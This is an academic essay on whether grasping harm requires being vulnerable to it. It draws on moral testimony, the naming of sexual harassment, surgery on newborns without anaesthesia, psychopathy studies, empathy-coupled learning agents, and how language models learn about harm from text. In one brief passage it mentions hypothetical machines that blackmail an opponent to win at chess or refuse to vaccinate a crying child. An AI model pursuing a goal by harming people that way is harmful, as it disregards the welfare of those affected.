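People also probably don't have to choose between trusting others and understanding for themselves. Hills has argued that trusting testimony makes it less likely that a belief will rest on understanding. Hazlett, in *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*, replies that one belief can rest on both, and that learning that something is true often makes people want to find out why. He imagines a naive soldier who believes she must always obey orders but is so repelled by an order to join a massacre that she can't carry it out. She may then know that taking part would be wrong without knowing why, and start to think about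 the ethics of war. The same could happen to Peter if he believed his housemates, but he has no reason to look for what he missed if he dismisses their judgement.

Someone who refuses to form moral beliefs on another person's word can still let it make him less confident in the beliefs he already has. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, compare this to ten people splitting a dinner bill. If one of them calculates his share as £17.88 and the other nine get £17.99, he should be less sure of his arithmetic. They argue that most of the usual objections to moral testimony don't apply to this use of it. A surgeon who thinks his patient is making a fuss should also be less sure if he learns that three experienced nurses disagree.

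### When there is no time to ask

Hills's account suggests a difficulty for anyone whose grasp of harm is second-hand. Suppose Peter is alone in the kitchen with a visiting candidate and a new housemate. The candidate makes a joke and the housemate goes quiet. Peter has to decide now whether to say something, and he can't ask the people whose judgement he trusts because they are out.

He has little to go on if they have told him only that one man was sexist and another wasn't. If they also explained what each man did and why it mattered, he has examples to compare with the joke. Jones made Peter unusually bad at such comparisons, but most people can learn from them. Medical students get better at reading X-rays partly because a teacher tells them, hundreds of times, which ones show a fracture. Testimony about many cases can likewise help someone learn to judge new ones, though no single piece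 of testimony would be enough.

Peter can also ask the new housemate whether she is all right. In most situations that call for a response to harm, the person who knows most about the harm is present. But to ask her, Peter has to notice that she has gone quiet and think that it might mean something. Someone who relies on asking needs at least enough skill to know when to ask.

Many urgent harms are easy to recognize. Anyone can see that a choking man needs help. Other decisions can wait, as when a cooperative's members spend a week discussing a candidate. The hard cases are both urgent and difficult to recognize, such as a woman on a bus trying to let a stranger know that the man beside her frightens her. If the stranger needed her signal explained, he would be too late to help. But he could have learned about such signals beforehand, from a friend or a newspaper, so he doesn't need to have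 been in her position.

Perhaps everyone's moral skill begins with other people's words. In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Matthew Jones (2025) asks philosophers to take seriously the idea that only testimony ultimately justifies moral beliefs, though he doesn't claim to show it is true. One of his arguments is that mathematics has child prodigies and ethics has none. He would expect a few gifted children to have worked out morality by thought alone if that were possible, whereas we should expect no prodigies if people have to learn it from parents, teachers and stories.

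In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains the absence of prodigies differently. Young people can be good at geometry, he says, but practical wisdom takes experience, and experience takes time. A defender of vulnerability accounts could add that some of this experience has to be painful. The absence of prodigies fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it whether children lack teaching or painful experience.

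One objection to the testimony view is that the first person to make a moral claim had nobody to learn it from. Erich Jones replies that this assumes a speaker must already know something before a listener can justifiably believe it on his word, and that we don't have to accept this assumption. For harm, a simpler answer is that the first person to say that something hurts can be the one it hurts. Someone who had never been hurt could learn from her and then teach others. On this view, people who cannot be harmed can still understand harm, but only if someone in their community can be harmed and can say what is wrong.

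### A harm without a name

Sometimes a sufferer can't describe the harm because her language has no word for it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses such a case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s. A distinguished professor repeatedly touched her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. The strain gave her neck and back pain. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left after eight years. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she gave personal reasons, and her claim failed.

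Wood then met other women at Cornell who had had similar experiences. In 1975, as they prepared to speak about it in public, they looked for a term that would cover both subtle and blatant behaviour, and chose "sexual harassment". Fricker says that Wood had until then suffered a hermeneutical injustice. People suffer one when they can't make sense of an important part of their lives because there is a gap in shared concepts, and the gap exists because people like them have had too little say in forming those concepts.

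Wood had what Cath would call gold knowledge of how the professor's behaviour felt, but she couldn't tell from that what kind of wrong it was. She could have described what he did, but an official in 1975 might well have taken it for an awkward flirtation. Once the term "sexual harassment" existed, an official could recognize the same description as a reason for leaving a job.

Wood saw the pattern only when she compared her own suffering with other women's. An outsider can also make comparisons. An official who had read a thousand claims might have noticed how many women left good jobs for personal reasons soon after starting to work for a particular man. He would have needed to ask what happened instead of asking for a category, and to keep the answers that didn't fit his form. Without those answers, anyone who learned about the period only from its records, as a language model would, might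 find the words "personal reasons" with no explanation.

Such gaps still exist. Chamberlain cites Michael Ray, who writes from prison that coercion and a lack of alternatives often force prisoners to describe their lives in terms that serve the people in charge. Ray thinks theorists should work with oppressed people to find better ways of interpreting what happens to them. An outsider who does this has to do more than believe what they are told, since a listener who simply believed Wood's answer would have thought she left for personal reasons.

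### Operations on newborns

Newborns can't tell anyone whether they are in pain. Into the 1980s, doctors in many hospitals operated on newborns, especially premature ones, with little or no anaesthesia. Anand and Hickey's review *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (1988, first published in 1987) traces this to a widespread belief that newborns might not be able to feel pain. Early researchers had seen babies respond to a pinprick by moving their whole bodies and concluded that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, played no part in the response. Other writers argued that babies who don't remember pain can't interpret it as adults do. Doctors also pointed out that newborns' nerves don't yet have all their myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals.

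Anand and Hickey answer that pain signals in adults also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Missing myelin only slows a signal, and in a baby the signal travels a shorter distance. Newborns have at least as many pain-sensing nerve endings per area of skin as adults, and the connections that carry sensation to the cortex form between 20 and 24 weeks of pregnancy.

Disbelief was probably only one of the reasons. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, states that many clinicians in the 1980s defended the practice by citing the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies felt no pain. According to *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, a Nigerian study, only 13% of the anaesthetists in an early survey thought newborns felt no pain. The survey seems to date from the late 1980s, when opinion was already changing, so the share may have been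 much higher before then. But some doctors evidently believed that babies felt pain and still gave it too little weight against the dangers of the drugs. Tyler (1988), in *Pain in the Neonate*, describes the reasons doctors gave for leaving newborns' pain untreated as rationalizations.

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Anand and his colleagues studied 16 premature babies who needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All 16 received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a form of curare, which paralyses the muscles but doesn't relieve pain. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opiate. The babies without fentanyl released significantly more adrenaline and other stress hormones. They also broke down more muscle protein over the next few days and had circulatory and metabolic complications that the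 fentanyl group did not.

Eight babies in each group is very few, but other trials had similar results. Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988) randomized 36 newborns having operations and found that adding the anaesthetic halothane reduced their stress response (*Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*). Anand and Hickey report that newborns under light anaesthesia had stress responses three to five times as large as adults', though shorter.

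Doctors in these operations were waiting for a sign of pain, but the curare they had given the babies prevented the usual signs, such as crying, grimacing or pulling away. Awake babies do give signs of pain. Trained listeners can tell a baby's cry of pain from one of hunger or fear, and in a randomized study of circumcision without anaesthetic, 90% of the circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16% of the others. In a similar study, babies who had a local anaesthetic showed no such changes. Since the anaesthetic blocked pain but left the rest of the procedure the same, this is good evidence that pain caused the changes.

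Anand and Hickey admit that they cannot determine from their data whether a newborn experiences pain as an older child does. But if anaesthesia prevents complications, doctors have a reason to use it whatever the baby feels. Stress hormones count as evidence of suffering partly because adults with raised levels can say that they are suffering. So doctors' knowledge of a patient who could not speak still depended on what other patients had told them.

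Somebody also had to speak for the babies. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, thinks that personal stories did as much as research to change practice. She mentions one, the story of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. His mother, Jill, made his case public.

The change is incomplete. According to *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, a baby in intensive care has about ten painful procedures a day and receives specific pain relief for fewer than a quarter of them, even counting comfort measures such as being held against the mother's skin. In the Nigerian study, every respondent agreed that newborns feel pain. Yet fewer than 20% of the doctors recognized pain when a baby had blood taken from a vein, and 32% recognized it when a baby had a heel prick.

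All these doctors could be hurt, and all had once been newborns. If having been able to suffer a harm were enough to understand it, they should have understood this one. This case doesn't refute vulnerability accounts, which say only that vulnerability is necessary for understanding harm. But hormone measurements and a mother's campaign helped correct the mistake, which the doctors' own vulnerability had not done.

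### Disabled people and their doctors

A sufferer can also speak clearly and still not be believed. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* (1999). Of those with serious and lasting disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. In a 2021 study by Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues, 82.4% of the 714 American physicians surveyed said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care.

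These figures don't strictly contradict each other. Someone can have a good life that is still worse than it would have been without her disability, and many people fall outside the 54.3% because their lives are not going well. The samples also come from different decades. But a doctor who assumes that a patient with a serious disability must have a bad life would be wrong about more than half the people in the first study.

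Doctors may make this mistake because they imagine becoming disabled themselves. A surgeon who thinks about being paralysed is likely to think about losing his work, his running and his independence. That may be a fair picture of the first month, but a patient who has used a wheelchair for 20 years has had time to find other work and other pleasures. The surgeon has consulted his own reaction first, which is the mistake Ginsburg attributed to her colleagues. His vulnerability may even make his judgement worse, because paralysis frightens him.

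The philosopher David Borman, whose view Chamberlain discusses, would tell the surgeon to ask. He thinks people are best placed to assess their own interests, so people with Down syndrome and their families, for instance, should judge how good or bad it is to live with the condition.

But sometimes an onlooker is right to disagree. Nussbaum thought so about the undernourished woman in India, and a doctor might suspect that a contented disabled patient has likewise got used to too little. The woman in India has never known anything better, so facts about her situation might change her mind. But a patient who became paralysed at 30 has lived both ways, and knows more about the difference than her doctor does. Neither people disabled from birth nor doctors who have never been disabled can make that comparison.

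Suppose a paralysed woman comes into hospital with pneumonia, too short of breath to speak. Her doctor has to decide how aggressively to treat her. If he goes by what he would feel in her place, he may conclude too quickly that she would not want a ventilator. Last year she told another doctor that she loved her life, and he wrote it in her notes. Unless her doctor knows that something has changed since then, he should treat her as someone who wants to live.

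## Does knowing about a harm move anyone to prevent it?

Suppose the doctor treating the paralysed woman reads her notes and believes them. He knows she loves her life and would want a ventilator. He might still not ask for one, because intensive care is nearly full and he would have to argue for an hour to get her a bed.

Defenders of vulnerability accounts can still appeal to cases like this. They can grant that people learn from others what a harm does, how bad it is and perhaps why it is bad, but deny that this knowledge moves anyone to prevent it. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never lead to moral action, a being that had learned about harm from other people's words might know everything the doctor knows and still do nothing to prevent it.

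This fallback claims, first, that knowing about a harm leads someone to act only when combined with something else, such as concern for the person harmed, and second, that only a being that can itself be harmed can have such concern. Many critics of vulnerability accounts would accept the first claim. The fallback also needs the second, but people who know about harm and don't care are evidence only for the first.

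### People who know and don't care

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and a habit of manipulating people. Manipulators need to know what other people feel and want, so psychopathy looks like a natural case of knowledge without concern. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) quotes the prison letters of Jack Henry Abbott, a repeat offender diagnosed with psychopathy. Abbott wrote that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination", and that he could imagine feeling them but didn't feel them.

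Nerantzi cites research linking psychopathic traits to weaker affective empathy but not to weaker cognitive empathy. The finding about cognitive empathy is less certain, because in some tests people with these traits were less accurate at telling whether someone was afraid, sad or happy.

It is harder to say whether people with psychopathy know right from wrong. Psychologists have tested this with a task designed for children. They describe acts that hurt someone, such as pulling hair, and acts that only break a rule, such as talking in class, and ask whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say talking would be all right but pulling hair would not. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair found that offenders with psychopathy did not reliably make this distinction.

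Nerantzi takes Blair's result to show that psychopaths treat every wrong as a breach of etiquette. Some of them explained that hitting a child is wrong because it's "not socially acceptable". But Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the offenders in Blair's small sample made the opposite mistake. They tended to say that none of the acts, including breaches of etiquette, would be all right, whoever allowed them. A prisoner who wanted to seem reformed might say that even if he knew that permission would make some of the acts all right.

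Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to prevent such strategic answers. They made 109 prisoners choose whether each act was a moral or a conventional wrong and, according to Levy, told them that half the acts belonged in each category, so calling every act a moral wrong would not have helped. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he classified the acts, but IQ and some components of the score did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

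Levy is not persuaded. Knowing how many acts belonged in each category helped the prisoners, and their results depended partly on intelligence. Those who scored higher on the emotional component of psychopathy also did worse. A clever prisoner might have sorted the acts by remembering which ones upset people, without seeing for himself why hurting someone is different from talking in class. But he would still have second-hand knowledge, and the fallback is about people who have such knowledge and don't act on it.

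In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), 102 students read dilemmas in which someone could do harm for a greater good. Those with more psychopathic traits were no more likely than the others to call the harmful act acceptable, but they were more likely to say they would do it. This fits the idea that their judgement influenced their choices less. The choices were hypothetical, though, and harming one person to save several isn't always callous. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) adds that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can reason about without the feelings that normally go with them.

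In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues investigated whether people with psychopathy can't share others' feelings or just don't do so unprompted. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* reproduces the publisher's account of the procedure. Participants first watched clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, as they would watch a favourite film. They then watched the clips again while trying to feel what one of the people felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to see which brain regions responded.

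During the first viewing, the regions that respond to a person's own actions, sensations and emotions were less active in the offenders than in the controls. When the researchers asked everyone to empathize, most of that difference disappeared. *Rational, emotional, or both?* likewise reports that people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks where they are told to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse on tasks where they aren't. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) notes that most earlier studies had only recorded people's reactions to pictures or sounds. Those studies could show that psychopaths don't respond normally, but not that they are unable to.

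These scans don't show what the offenders felt on the second viewing, which is why *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative." The scans also don't show that an offender who tried to empathize would then help anyone. If the interpretation is right, the offenders could share other people's feelings to some extent but usually didn't unless someone asked them to, and nobody asks them to during a crime.

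Danziger's patients had never felt pain, but their affective empathy scores were normal. Meffert's offenders could feel a painful touch on their own hands, but responded less than other people when they saw someone else receive one. Both groups were small, and Véliz may be right that callous people are less sensitive to pain. Still, it seems someone can have plenty of experience of pain and little concern for people in pain, or the reverse.

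This leaves the second claim of the fallback untested. Véliz doesn't think sentience is enough for moral agency, so a callous man who can suffer doesn't count against her view. A counterexample would have to be someone who cares about others but can't suffer, and no human being fits that description.

### Are machines like psychopaths?

Journalists often call AI systems psychopaths, and Nerantzi thinks the comparison is partly right. She means the controlled, strategic psychopath who succeeds in business, not the impulsive one who ends up in prison. Such a person and an AI system can both choose effective means to their goals, and neither has compassion or guilt to hold them back.

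Comparing AI systems to psychopaths also has limits, because a psychopath is a conscious person who could feel compassion if not for some impairment. Nerantzi thinks current AI systems lack compassion for a more basic reason, since there is no good evidence that they feel anything. So we can't use findings about psychopaths, such as that they can empathize when asked to, to judge whether a machine could.

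Their goals also come from different sources. Nerantzi compares both to *homo economicus*, the perfectly selfish agent of economic theory, and cites the worry that a machine built to win at chess might blackmail its opponent. But that machine need not be selfish. It disregards the opponent because the people who set its goal left his interests out of it. They could have included them, although Véliz's example of a machine that refuses to vaccinate a crying child shows how badly a simple goal can go wrong.

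People may need feelings to be motivated by their goals. Nerantzi describes Elliott, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After a tumour and an operation damaged his frontal lobes, Elliott felt very little and could not make even trivial choices, such as when to schedule an appointment. Damasio suspected that without feelings, Elliott could not value one option above another. A chess program feels nothing, as far as anyone can tell, but it can choose between moves because its programmers gave it a way to score positions. If a machine can get its values in this way, engineers can choose whether to include people's welfare among them.

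### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man ran simulations in which self-regulating agents shared food only when a partner's distress counted as their own. They based the simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh.

One agent, the feeder, has food, and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a one-in-ten chance of falling to Low, where it stays until the agent eats. The feeder can either eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets its partner's energy to High. The run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

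The feeder learns by trial and error, and its reward at each step is the fall in a quantity called drive, which measures how far an agent is from the state it should be in. Drive is 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. (These are the negative logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05, the numbers that express how desirable each state is.) In some conditions the feeder's drive depends only on its own energy. In others Yoshida and Man coupled it to the partner's, using this formula:

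D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They compared four conditions and ran each one 20 times.

| Condition | Can the feeder see its partner's energy? | Does its partner's drive count? | What the feeder learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To pass food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when its partner was Low |

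To see why, consider a single step in which the feeder is High and its partner is Low. If the feeder passes the food, its partner's drive falls from 3.00 to 0.05. A coupled feeder gains half of that fall, about 1.47. By not eating, it takes a one-in-ten chance of becoming Low itself, an expected loss of about 0.29, so passing the food is clearly worthwhile. A feeder that can only see its partner's hunger has the same expected loss and gains nothing from passing the food.

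With these numbers, the coupled feeder still eats first when both agents are Low, because it gains about 2.94 at that step by eating and 1.47 by passing the food.

Yoshida and Man also tested agents in two harder worlds. In one, the feeder had to carry food along a row of five squares to reach its partner. In the other, two agents moved freely around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without coupling did not learn to help in either world.

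The failure in the field is more interesting, because there even a selfish agent had a reason to keep its partner alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect agents that depend on each other to cooperate for this kind of reason. But these agents may have given too little weight to the future. Each had a one-in-2,000 chance of an accident at each step, and the learning method discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a rescue 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. Agents that planned further ahead, or needed each other more often, might have learned to help.

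### Concern without vulnerability

In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the agents that could only observe their partner received rewards only for their own energy. They were indifferent to the partner because their reward left it out, just as the chess machine's goal leaves out its opponent. The experiment shows that information about another's need doesn't create a motive to help in an agent whose only motive is to look after itself. It doesn't show that an agent must be vulnerable before it will help.

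Both the observers and the coupled agents needed to look after themselves, but only the coupled agents had a stake in their partner's energy, and that stake accounted for the difference in their behavior. Yoshida and Man did not test agents without the need to look after themselves, but the formula suggests what would happen. If D(self) is removed, passing food to a hungry partner still earns a reward of 1.47, and the feeder no longer loses any reward by doing so. A feeder that still had to eat might starve itself, which would end the run, but one that needed no food could pass it at every step. Its partner would do better than with any feeder that sometimes stopped to eat.

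So the result supports a need for concern, but not a need for vulnerability. In an earlier version of the paper, Yoshida and Man write that helping seems to need some motivation "beyond each individual's homeostasis". They define vulnerability as a body becoming less able to look after itself when it is in a bad state. The feeder in the simplest task hardly meets that definition, because until the run ends it can eat just as easily when hungry as when full.

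A defender could reply that coupling extends a drive the agent already has for itself, and that concern for others has to start from such a drive. Concern may well have evolved this way in animals, but that doesn't make it the only way to get concern, since an engineer can write D(partner) into a formula without D(self). The defender might fairly answer that a number in a formula isn't really concern. But the coupled agents presumably feel nothing either, so by that standard the simulation contains no concern and can't support either side.

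The simulation also leaves out an option people have, which is to escape someone's distress without relieving it. A hungry partner adds 1.50 to a coupled feeder's drive, and the feeder can reduce this only by passing food. It would do better if it could switch off the coupling, which would remove the whole 1.50 with no loss, whereas passing food removes slightly less and has an expected loss of 0.29. A visitor upset by a patient's groans can do much the same by going to the cafeteria. But if he is concerned for the patient for her own sake, leaving doesn't give him what he wants, because she is still in pain. A good helper, vulnerable or not, needs to be concerned for the other person's sake.

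### Learning to read a partner

Yoshida and Man have better evidence for vulnerability in a further experiment, where the feeder had to infer its partner's energy from outward signs. A fixed rule, the same for both agents, turned each agent's energy into an "expression", five numbers that the other agent could observe. The feeder had access to its own energy and expression, so it could train a small network, called a self-decoder, to infer energy from expression. It then applied the network to its partner's expression.

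This is a simple version of the idea that people understand others by extending what they know of themselves, and it worked. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived over 20 runs in the five-square world. In the last column, the network had random settings and never learned.

| What the feeder did with its reading of its partner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
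| Only observed | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Only had its drive coupled to it | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

In this world, each agent's energy falls by 0.003 per step, and the run ends when either agent's energy reaches −1. A partner that starts at the ideal level of 0 and never eats therefore lasts about 333 steps. The feeders that only observed could read their partners' hunger through a trained decoder, but their partners did about as well as they would have alone.

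With the untrained decoder, a feeder with a stake in a badly garbled reading of its partner still kept both alive much longer, on average, than one with a good reading and no stake, which surprised Yoshida and Man. The wide error margins suggest that some of these runs went well and others badly, and the effect didn't appear in the simplest task, so it would be unwise to read much into the result.

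Other agents' reports should be able to train the same decoder, though Yoshida and Man did not try this. The decoder learns from many pairs of an expression and the energy level behind it, which the feeder gets from its own body. A feeder with no energy level of its own could instead watch its partners and ask them how hungry they were. Since the same rule produces everyone's expressions, honest answers would give it equivalent pairs, and it should learn equally well. If bodies differed, answers would teach a feeder more than its own body could, much as Savana Redding's account taught the justices more than their memories of changing for gym.

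There is some human evidence that people can learn to recognise a harm they cannot feel from the reports of those who can. Danziger's patients judged pain from faces about as well as other people did, and they can't have learned to do so by feeling pain and noticing their own expressions. This method depends on somebody being able to feel the state and report it truthfully. An agent with a similar body could begin to recognise the state in someone who has never reported anything, such as a newborn, but a similar body isn't always enough, since doctors once operated on newborns without anaesthetic.

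### Is indifference a kind of ignorance?

In all these cases, an agent can know about a harm and not care. Atiq thinks there is one kind of knowledge that would make this impossible. He calls it knowledge by acquaintance, which is the knowledge a person has of a headache by feeling it, as distinct from knowing truths about it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suffering consists of a pain and a felt aversion to that pain.
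2. To be acquainted with another person's suffering would be to feel that very pain and that very aversion, not copies of them.
3. Nothing about how an aversion feels marks it as belonging to one person in particular, so anyone who felt it would feel it as her own.
4. So anyone acquainted with another's suffering would want it to stop, at least to some degree.

The third step is the most doubtful. Atiq supports it by asking us to imagine two people who share part of a brain and feel a single headache, each as her own. He also discusses a real case, the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are joined by a band of tissue. When one twin hurts herself, both cry. But after a fall from a sledge, Krista said that she felt her sister's pain and that it didn't hurt her. She may have felt the pain without the aversion, which would suggest that the two are separable. Atiq thinks it more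 likely that the link between the brains carried only part of the feeling, since Krista later cried too and agreed this was because her sister was hurt. He says he isn't sure what to make of the case.

Atiq accepts that even the kindest nurse probably lacks this acquaintance with her patient's pain. He replies that lacking something can explain an outcome even when nobody could have had it. For example, a mathematician may miss a prize because he spent his life trying to prove something that has no proof. But kind and callous people both lack acquaintance with other people's pain, so that lack can't explain the difference between them.

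Atiq explains the difference through empathy. A person who feels distress at another's pain has something like acquaintance with that pain, and she can either stay and help or find a way to stop feeling the distress. Atiq compares stopping the feeling, for example by taking an anti-empathy pill, to refusing to believe an unwelcome truth. He says that someone who stays and helps shows intellectual courage, which gives him an answer to the visitor who goes to the cafeteria. But this is an odd account of why good people stay, because a nurse who sits with a frightened man usually does it for his sake. Atiq grants that this is the obvious objection.

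It is less clear what Atiq can say about someone who feels no distress, since that person has nothing to be brave about. He thinks such people have a reason to try to imagine the other person's suffering. If Meffert's interpretation is right, many psychopaths could do this to some extent, so it would be fair to blame them for not trying.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Nerantzi quotes, thinks a person can be indifferent to a harm without being ignorant of it. A man who can't see why your injury should count against what he is doing still treats it as if it doesn't count, and Scanlon thinks others can blame him for that attitude, whatever he knows. If that is right, a callous person could learn every fact about a harm and still be indifferent to it.

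Atiq's acquaintance works much like Yoshida and Man's coupling. It would move a person because the sufferer's aversion would become her own, just as half of the partner's drive becomes the feeder's. It would also make her suffer, so a being that nothing could hurt could never have it. But the doctor with the paralysed patient doesn't have it either, so if he spends the hour arguing for a bed, he does it without ever having felt what the patient feels.

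## How well do language models respond to harms they know only from text?

Language models learn about harm from what people have written. Recent models' ratings of how strongly words relate to emotion, touch or morality come fairly close to people's, and readers often prefer a model's sympathetic replies to human ones. Models do worse at bringing up feelings nobody has asked about, and at speaking for people described mostly by outsiders. There is much less evidence about whether talking to a model leaves people better off.

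A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing. For each word in that writing, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave that word. Suppose a patient wrote, "The numbness is bad, but the worst part is that I can't play." If the model gave "play" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce these penalties, so it might later give "play" a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. A model that predicts well over millions of sentences has almost certainly picked up a good deal about what bothers patients.

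Developers then have people compare replies and pick the better one, and train the model to produce more replies like the ones picked. This teaches it how people like to be answered, which is different from what harms them. Raters may prefer a reply because it is perceptive or because it agrees with them.

Language models learn from more second-hand information than any person has ever had. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a human would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. A model may also have nothing else to go on, because if it can't be harmed, it has no experience of being hurt to extrapolate from, unlike the people in earlier examples. Many current models also learn from images and sound, but those aren't experiences of being hurt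 either. Still, people who could be hurt wrote most of what models learn from, so a model's success can't show that anyone would understand harm in a world where nobody had suffered.

### What text carries of felt experience

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants are gone and have left only a huge archive of text. They ask how much the visitors could learn from it about how the inhabitants perceived the world.

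To try this with human language, they had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds are. The models received only names or numbers, such as a colour's code. Each prompt gave three pairs with human ratings as examples, then a new pair to rate. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a trumpet. For pitch and consonants, the researchers could also measure how well people agreed with one another, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they did.

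Pitch and colour may be easy for language models because much of how people perceive them can be worked out from numbers. Two notes are an octave apart when one has double the frequency of the other, and anyone can read in a music textbook that such notes sound alike. The word "oboe" conveys much less about how the instrument sounds. Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what can be learned from text, since a better learner might learn more from the same text.

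Knowing which experiences are similar is only part of knowing what it is like to have them. People born blind know which colours are similar. A model could likewise learn that a burn feels more like a scald than a cramp, and still have only what Cath calls bronze knowledge of all three. None of the six tests concerned pain.

Xu, Peng and colleagues covered more kinds of experience but in less detail. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features and compared the ratings with those of thousands of people. For each feature, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no such shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on features that don't mention the body, such as whether a thing is good or bad, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual features.

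In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's ratings with people's on single features. The ratings correlated at over 0.90 for how good or bad things are, and at 0.58 for how much a thing involves the feet or legs. On sensations inside the body, which are closer to pain, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other.

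This pattern is fairly encouraging for learning about harm from text, because knowing how much people hate nausea matters more to a doctor than knowing which muscles it involves. But these are average ratings of single words, and a model that rates "numbness" as unpleasant may still not work out that it would be disastrous for a violinist.

Those models are now several generations old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were all close to the best available early this year. In one task, the models rated how strongly nouns relate to emotion, touch, morality and other features. In another, they responded freely to abstract words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories such as feelings, social life and word association.

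| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 given features | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| List what comes to mind for 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List what comes to mind for 236 abstract words, half of them about emotion | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Larger models were better at rating but not at listing. The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. For the word "dependence", a person might think of resenting the nurse who dresses him, while a model might list "reliance". In some smaller models, the researchers also found internal features that track dimensions such as the social one. When they strengthened these features, the models listed more answers of the matching kind.

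The models seem to have much of the relevant information but not use it unless someone asks. Connolly's blind participants similarly knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort fruit by colour. This is a worrying weakness in a helper, because a patient who says "fine" hasn't asked anyone to think about fear. But listing associations is a different task from helping someone, and a model that answers "dependence" with a synonym might still respond to a frightened man by asking what frightens him. The result is a reason to test what models notice unprompted in realistic cases, but we can't predict the outcome of such a test from it.

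### Descriptions by outsiders

People outside a group often write the text about it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why this should affect language models. A blind woman who complains online about her landlord rarely mentions that she is blind, and when the words "a blind person" do appear, the writer may well be sighted. A model told to answer as a blind person will therefore draw heavily on what sighted people have written.

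To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, for example about what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then had four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answer in the same roles, and measured which human answers the models' answers most resembled.

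Four models and six measures of resemblance gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question about what belonging to it is like. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24. The number was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people, perhaps because White people seldom mention their race. When asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is probably not where a blind person with opinions about immigration would start.

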